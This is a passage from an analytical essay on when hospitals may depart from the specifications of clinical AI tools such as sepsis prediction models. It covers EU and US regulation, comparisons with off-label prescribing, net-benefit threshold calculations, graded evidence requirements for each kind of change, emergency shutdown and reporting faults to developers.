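A hospital below the limit can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, which concerns what the system is for. If it writes a prompt that turns a general chatbot into an emergency triage tool, it may take on a provider's duties without training anything. The original developer would normally have to help with documentation and testing, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Google's ban on clinical use through the Gemini API might be enough. A hospital that ignored the ban could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

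### Whose intent counts in US law

Under US device law, a product's intended use depends on the intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. For Epic's sepsis model, that is normally Epic. The responsible party is much less clear if a developer disclaims medical use and a hospital writes the prompt "Read each patient's notes every hour and warn me about sepsis."

The disclaimer helps the developer, but regulators can also consider the developer's marketing. OpenAI invites customers to "embed AI into clinical, research, and operational applications". Its examples are mostly tasks such as summarising charts and writing documentation, so the marketing is better evidence that OpenAI intends its models for hospital work than that it intends them to detect sepsis.

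The hospital has a more specific medical purpose. It chose the disease, wrote the instruction and connected the model to patients' records, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as the maker of a new device. The exemption for practitioners may not cover an organisation, though the hospital might argue that its doctors were only adapting a tool for their own practice. A doctor who asks a chatbot one question about one patient has a much better argument that they are simply practising medicine.

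If neither the developer's intent nor the hospital's counts, an hourly sepsis alert could go unreviewed because its purpose is stated only in a prompt. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* describes a similar gap, in which language models are used in medicine without review because their developers did not design them for medical purposes.

Regulators could close the gap by classifying a model according to what it does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that models which provide therapy-like functions should count as medical devices, citing documented harms that include suicides. This approach works well for a product that behaves like a therapist most of the time. But if regulators applied it to every function a model can perform, almost all general-purpose models would be medical devices, since nearly any of them will suggest a diagnosis if asked. A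 narrower rule could treat the prompt, the model and the connection to patient records as one product. That rule would cover the hospital's sepsis alert but not the general model. It would also require the hospital to seek authorisation, even though the hospital may know very little about how the model works.

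## What should a deployer have to show before departing from the specification?

Legal permission is a poor guide to safety, so how much evidence a hospital should have before departing from the specification is partly an ethical question. Three answers are worth taking seriously: the hospital should follow the specification, adapt every tool to its site, or adapt only within limits that the developer or a regulator has accepted beforehand.

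### Follow the specification

Developers often know things about a tool that a hospital can't easily discover. Without Epic's warning that version 2's first-hour scores were unreliable, a hospital might have relied on them for months before noticing the problem. Warnings in a manual can contain the same kind of knowledge. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) describes *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot whose manual warned against using it for prostate removal in obese patients. A surgeon used it on an obese patient anyway, and the patient had serious complications and died of them four years later.

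A firm rule also protects hospitals from a predictable bias. Staff hear every false alert but may never learn about a missed case, so most of the pressure is to make a tool alert less often. If hospitals judged each change on its merits, they would probably approve too many that reduce alerts but cause the tool to miss more patients.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) comes close to this position. Its *Off-label use of a medical device* advises staff to use devices as the manufacturer describes and warns that any other use without the manufacturer's approval is at their own risk. It allows for the rare case in which no suitable device exists.

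The specification may provide little assurance that a system will work well at a particular hospital. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) cites a review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on outside data. A hospital that follows the instructions exactly may still be using a tool that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

A defender of the rule can reasonably reply that a failing tool is a reason to complain to the developer or stop using it, but not to build an untested replacement. Evidence that the supplied version fails is not evidence that the hospital's version will work. But if a new threshold would fix most of the problem and stopping would leave patients with no warning system, the rule could do more harm than it prevents.

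### Adapt by default

A hospital that keeps the supplied threshold is also making a choice, because it accepts whatever mix of missed cases and false alerts that threshold produces on its wards. Youssef and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, want hospitals to run a model silently before they use it and then fine-tune it on the data they collect. They say that even a small amount of local data can be valuable, and that other industries already monitor and retrain their models routinely. *From bedside to bench* similarly suggests updating or recalibrating a model, or building versions for particular populations, where outside tests reveal differences.

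Those other industries can often check their models' results more easily, though. An online shop can learn within minutes whether a customer bought what its model recommended, but a hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient had sepsis. The answer also depends on how sepsis is defined, and the model's alert may itself have changed the outcome. Many independent hospitals also test few of their models, so a rule to adapt by default would lead them to alter models whose performance they don't measure.

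Supporters could answer that hospitals should test by default and adapt only when a test finds a problem. That is sensible, but it gives up much of the original position, which made local changes the default. A hospital that finds a problem also may not need to retrain the model. In the English Covid-19 study, changing the threshold alone produced most of the gain in sensitivity.

### Adapt within agreed limits

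A hospital and a developer can agree in advance what the hospital may change, how it will test the change, and what result would justify using it. This combines the developer's knowledge of the model with the hospital's data, and it sets the limits before anyone favours a particular result or staff are complaining about alarms. The FDA's change control plans and the EU's more lenient treatment of planned changes are both based on this idea.

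*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* reports a pilot survey in which respondents disagreed about whether health professionals should use AI only for its designed purpose. Even those who wanted flexibility accepted that off-label use was risky, and one suggested requiring ethical approval. Whitney et al. argue that developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients should share responsibility for the off-label use of imaging AI, since banning it could deprive patients of some of its benefits.

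Kim doubts that plans of this kind suit machine learning. Someone updating ordinary software usually knows which function will change. With a model, even using different random starting numbers for fine-tuning can drastically change its behaviour, so a list of permitted changes doesn't firmly limit what the new version will do. An agreement can avoid much of this problem by limiting the results instead. For example, a hospital could use a retrained model only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one in each large group of patients. But this protects only the groups and outcomes included in the tests.

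It also matters who writes the limits, because a developer might draw them narrowly to avoid liability or widely to attract customers. Davis points out that the FDA's 2023 draft guidance neither required nor encouraged developers to consider the safety of off-label use in their plans, so a plan may leave out the departures that hospitals want most. An agreement signed in 2019 also could not have covered Covid-19.

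Agreed limits are still the best of the three answers for hospitals that can get them. Many can't, because they lack bargaining power or the developer offers no such plan, so they need another way to decide.

### The analogy with off-label prescribing

Much off-label prescribing has little evidence behind it. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that 21% of prescriptions are off-label and that only 27% of those have evidence of safety and efficacy. If so, about 15% of all prescriptions are off-label and lack such evidence.

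Medicine tolerates off-label use partly because banning it can do more harm, since some sick children would go without treatment. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* notes that off-label use is common in children because fewer medicines are authorised for them, even though it brings more uncertainty and a higher risk of adverse effects. A children's hospital that has no sepsis model designed for its patients could make the same argument for trying one designed for adults.

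The analogy therefore suggests that a lack of approval is not evidence that a use is harmful, and that whoever departs from the label should have a reason. Doctors who prescribe off-label take responsibility for the decision, as *The Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out, and they have a duty to base it on sound evidence. Judging by the 27% figure, they often prescribe without that evidence, so hospitals shouldn't treat the history of off-label prescribing as a model of good practice.

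The analogy is imperfect. A drug's chemistry is the same everywhere, so a doctor who prescribes a heart drug for migraine can draw on what other doctors have learned about it, including which doses are dangerous, even though patients respond differently. A retrained model is a new product with no history, and even an unchanged model's performance depends on how local staff record their data. MIT News reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie have proposed giving AI systems labels like those on prescription drugs. Such labels could help hospitals, but a developer's label would stop being accurate once a hospital retrained the model.

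A software change also affects every patient at once, whereas a prescription affects one patient, whom the doctor can watch and take off the drug. Suppose a hospital treats 50,000 patients a year, 3% of whom develop sepsis, and a change lowers its sepsis model's sensitivity from 60% to 55%. The model will miss 75 more patients a year, or about one every five days. Those patients will be spread across so many wards and shifts that no one doctor will see enough of them to notice the change.

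Consent is harder too. The MHRA says that staff must tell a patient during the consent procedure if they will use a device off-label, and note it on the patient's record. This works for an operation, but a patient with a fever can't make much use of being told that the hospital has moved an alert threshold from 30 to 25. A hospital committee that includes patients could review such changes on everyone's behalf, although this would protect patients less than the right to refuse.

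Doctors may also be worse at judging AI than drugs. Davis argues that they lack the expertise to make a fully informed decision about using an AI device off-label. Kim develops this point with a distinction from Krishnamoorthy, Sjoding and Wiens between mechanistic and empirical evidence. Mechanistic reasoning often works for a catheter, because a doctor can compare the tube's width and flow rate with a new vein. But it took testing to reveal that Adderall, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, reduces appetite, because nobody could have worked that out from its approved purpose. Kim puts AI models in the same category as drugs, so evidence for a new use has to come from testing the model on cases of that kind.

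That is right for retraining and for new patients, but too strict for some simpler changes. For example, lowering an alert threshold adds alerts without removing any, unless the hospital mutes repeats. A hospital can know this without a trial, though it still has to count how many of the new alerts are false.

In one respect, hospitals have less excuse for untested changes to a model than prescribers have for untested uses of a drug. The only way to learn what a drug does to a patient is to give it to someone, but a hospital can run a changed model on thousands of patients without using its output in their care.

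### Weighing missed cases against false alerts

Even good test results don't settle whether a change is an improvement, because most changes trade one kind of error for another. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure called net benefit that puts both errors on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

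TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of patients. The term p is the risk at which whatever staff do in response to an alert becomes worthwhile.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the harm of a false alert divided by the benefit of a true one. Suppose a doctor thinks it is only just worth acting when a patient's risk of sepsis is 10%. Of 100 patients at that risk, 10 have sepsis and 90 don't. Because acting is only just worthwhile, the benefit to the 10 equals the burden on the 90. Each false alert therefore does one ninth as much harm as a true alert does good, which matches the formula's 0.1/0.9.

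In a hypothetical hospital, 3% of patients develop sepsis. The hospital's model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94 at the supplied threshold, and 0.80 and 0.81 at a lower one. The table shows the results per 1,000 patients, including net benefit, which is measured in true alerts. The last column is for a hospital that ignores the model and acts on every patient.

| | Supplied threshold | Lower threshold | Act on everyone |
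|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| False alerts | 58 | 184 | 970 |
| Net benefit if p = 2% | 16.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Net benefit if p = 4.5% | 15.3 | 15.3 | −15.7 |
| Net benefit if p = 10% | 11.5 | 3.5 | −77.8 |

The lower threshold finds 6 more cases than the supplied one but produces about 126 more false alerts, or 21 for each extra case. It is better only if the hospital accepts that exchange, which means p must be below about 4.5%, the point where p/(1 − p) equals 1/21.

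These numbers are realistic. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases at Mass General Brigham but also flagged 19% of the patients without sepsis. Compared with the threshold that caught 60%, it produced roughly 18 extra false alerts for each extra case caught.

A reasonable p depends on what the hospital does after an alert. If a nurse spends ten minutes rechecking the patient, the invented hospital would spend three and a half hours of nursing time on false alerts for each extra case, which many hospitals would accept. If the patient is given antibiotics straight away, 21 people would receive unnecessary drugs for each extra case, and the hospital might well refuse. Two hospitals with identical patients and models could therefore be right to choose different thresholds.

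Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing p after looking at the results. A hospital should first decide on a reasonable range for p by comparing the harm of a missed case with that of an unnecessary response, and only then check which option does best across that range. Otherwise, it could pick a value of p that favours the threshold it already wanted. The hospital also shouldn't confuse p, which is a risk, with the alert threshold, which is a score.

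Net benefit counts the hundredth false alert of the day as no worse than the first, although tired staff may start to ignore them all. It also gives full credit for a true alert even if doctors were already treating the patient. Its inputs are also estimates. If the lower threshold catches only 70% of cases, the invented hospital catches three more cases instead of six, with 42 more false alerts for each, and the break-even point falls to about 2.3%.

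### How much proof each change needs

No established standard sets out how much evidence a hospital needs for each kind of change, so what follows is a matter of judgement. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* supports the general approach. It argues that validation requirements should depend on how widely a hospital will use a model and on the clinical consequences, rather than being set at one universal minimum.

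A hospital may need more proof for a departure than for the supplied version, because the people who propose a change often also design the test, and a mistake can harm patients for months before anyone sees it. Vickers and colleagues say that the rational choice is generally the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. By that reasoning, a person in a hurry should take a bus route that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35, even with little data. But the passenger has no stake in either route and soon finds out about a mistake.

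A hospital should therefore need more proof for a departure when an error could do severe harm, when the hospital would be slow to notice and reverse the error, and when the change widens the tool's use. The table applies this to the six kinds of change. It splits threshold and workflow changes into two categories each because the proof needed depends heavily on the direction of the change.

| Change | What the hospital should show first |
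|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Staff can handle the extra alerts, and the extra cases are worth them |
| Raise the threshold | How many septic patients would lose their alert, and how staff will find them |
| Retrain the model | Higher net benefit than the old model on the same patients, with no serious loss in any large group |
| Add new patients | Good results in those patients, at a threshold chosen for them |
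| Add a new purpose | Better decisions, and a trial of patients' outcomes if the score could deny anyone care |
| Change who responds, or how | A short pilot that measures response times and workload |
| Remove the human check | Records showing that the check rarely corrects the tool, followed by a trial |
| Restrict the tool or switch it off | Another way to find the patients it would have flagged |

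Raising a threshold requires more proof than lowering it because staff are less likely to notice the harm. The change affects only patients whose highest score falls between the old and new thresholds, or whose alert would come later, so even a small hospital can pull a year of those records and read every sepsis case among them.

A retrained model has to outperform the one it replaces, because the hospital already has a working model and adequate results don't justify the risk of new, unknown faults. The hospital should also keep the old version ready to run so that it can reverse the change within minutes.

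The MHRA's advice on laboratory tests is a useful precedent for using a system on a new group of patients. If a laboratory has no alternative to running a test on a type of sample the manufacturer doesn't recommend, it is responsible for the result and should have "strong data" to support it. It is fair to ask the same of a hospital that uses an adult sepsis model on children. A resting heart rate of 120 is normal in a toddler but alarming in an adult, so the model could raise alerts for healthy children all day. A doctor with no better tool might reasonably look at the score of one very sick child and tell the family how uncertain it is. But the hospital should run a silent trial before switching the alerts on for every child.

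The way a tool is used can change without anyone deciding to change it. Kim describes how this could happen with Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which flags brain scans so that a physician looks at the urgent ones first. If doctors notice that its flags are usually right, they may start to treat a flag as a diagnosis, and that habit could become normal care without any study of whether it is reliable. Kim doesn't claim this has happened. A hospital can watch for it by checking whether doctors still diagnose strokes in patients the tool didn't flag, and how long those patients wait.

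A deployer should have to meet the highest burden of proof to remove the human check from a tool with many false alerts. At the supplied threshold, 58 of every 76 patients flagged at the hypothetical hospital don't have sepsis. If the software ordered antibiotics by itself, all 58 would get them. Before considering this, the hospital should record how often clinicians overrule the tool and how often they are right to do so.

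For any change, the hospital can adopt the MHRA's minimum for using devices off-label: a written risk assessment, precautions to reduce the risk, and regular reviews of the assessment. The MHRA intends this minimum for cases where no suitable device exists, so the scale above is more permissive than the MHRA's advice.

### Switching a tool off in an emergency

A hospital shouldn't have to prove that a tool is failing before switching it off in an emergency. A plausible and continuing danger, like the one at the University of Michigan early in the pandemic, is enough to justify a temporary stop, because a proper test could take weeks and the hospital can turn the tool's alerts back on at any time. One named person on every shift should have the power to order a stop.

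The proof should come after the hospital stops the tool. The hospital should tell staff at once that the alerts have stopped, because a nurse who doesn't know may take the lack of alerts as a good sign. It should start another form of screening the same day, such as a simple checklist of vital signs, and set a date within a week or two for deciding whether to restart the tool. Without a date, a temporary stop can become permanent without anybody weighing the consequences. At the invented hospital, the model flags 18 septic patients per 1,000. Doctors would find many of them without it, but some would probably wait longer for treatment.

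In an emergency, a hospital should need less evidence than usual to stop using a tool, but no less to replace it with a new or hastily retrained model, because past data resemble current patients least during a crisis. If the hospital has no time to test a replacement, it should use a method that staff already know.

### When following the instructions is riskier

Sometimes the evidence supports departing from the specification. Suppose a developer instructs hospitals not to change the alert threshold of its sepsis tool, and one hospital finds that the tool catches only 30% of local cases. A lower threshold would catch 60%. The developer promises an update in six months, during which the hospital expects 20,000 patients, 600 of them with sepsis. If the hospital follows the instructions until then, 180 more septic patients will go without an alert than if it lowers the threshold now.

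Most of those 180 would get prompt treatment anyway. In the 2021 Michigan study, 22% of the septic patients whom the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. If the same share applied here, an alert might have sped up treatment for about 40 people. This estimate is rough, and the hospital would have to weigh it against the extra false alerts, but slower treatment for 40 patients would be a serious harm to accept from a rule meant to keep patients safe.

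Once a hospital has evidence like this, it should have to justify keeping the supplied threshold. It should also hold both thresholds to the same standard, and not demand a randomised trial of the lower one while accepting the supplied one untested.

The hospital should then choose the smallest departure that removes the danger. It might not need one if it can add a separate screening check without changing the tool. If that isn't enough, a new threshold is easier to test and reverse than a retrained model. A morally justified change can still be unlawful, though, and under Europe's AI Act the hospital may have to suspend the tool instead.

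### Telling the developer

A hospital that finds a serious fault should tell the developer even if it has already fixed the fault for its own patients, because other hospitals may be running the same version. In *Taylor*, the court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital about the robot's dangers. A developer can warn other hospitals only if it knows about the danger, and hospitals are often the first to discover dangers in AI tools.

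The report should include the version, the threshold, the number of patients tested, what went wrong, and what the hospital changed. If the developer doesn't know what the hospital changed, it may blame the original model for a fault the hospital introduced, or send an update that undoes the repair.

Few formal channels exist for reporting departures from a specification. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 discussion of medical tools built on language models. Participants suggested that clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors" for tools that drift beyond their purpose, since patients may not recognise the problem. They also wanted a system for reporting devices used outside their intended scope. These were participants' views, not MHRA policy, but such reporting would be just as useful for sepsis models.

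Hospitals have reasons not to report problems to the developer. A report could reveal a breach of contract, give a patient's lawyer useful evidence, or lead the developer to withdraw its support. A hospital can reduce these risks by negotiating protection for safety reports before it buys the tool. It can also inform the developer without asking for permission. If the developer does nothing about a serious fault, the hospital should go to the regulator, because a local repair doesn't protect patients elsewhere.
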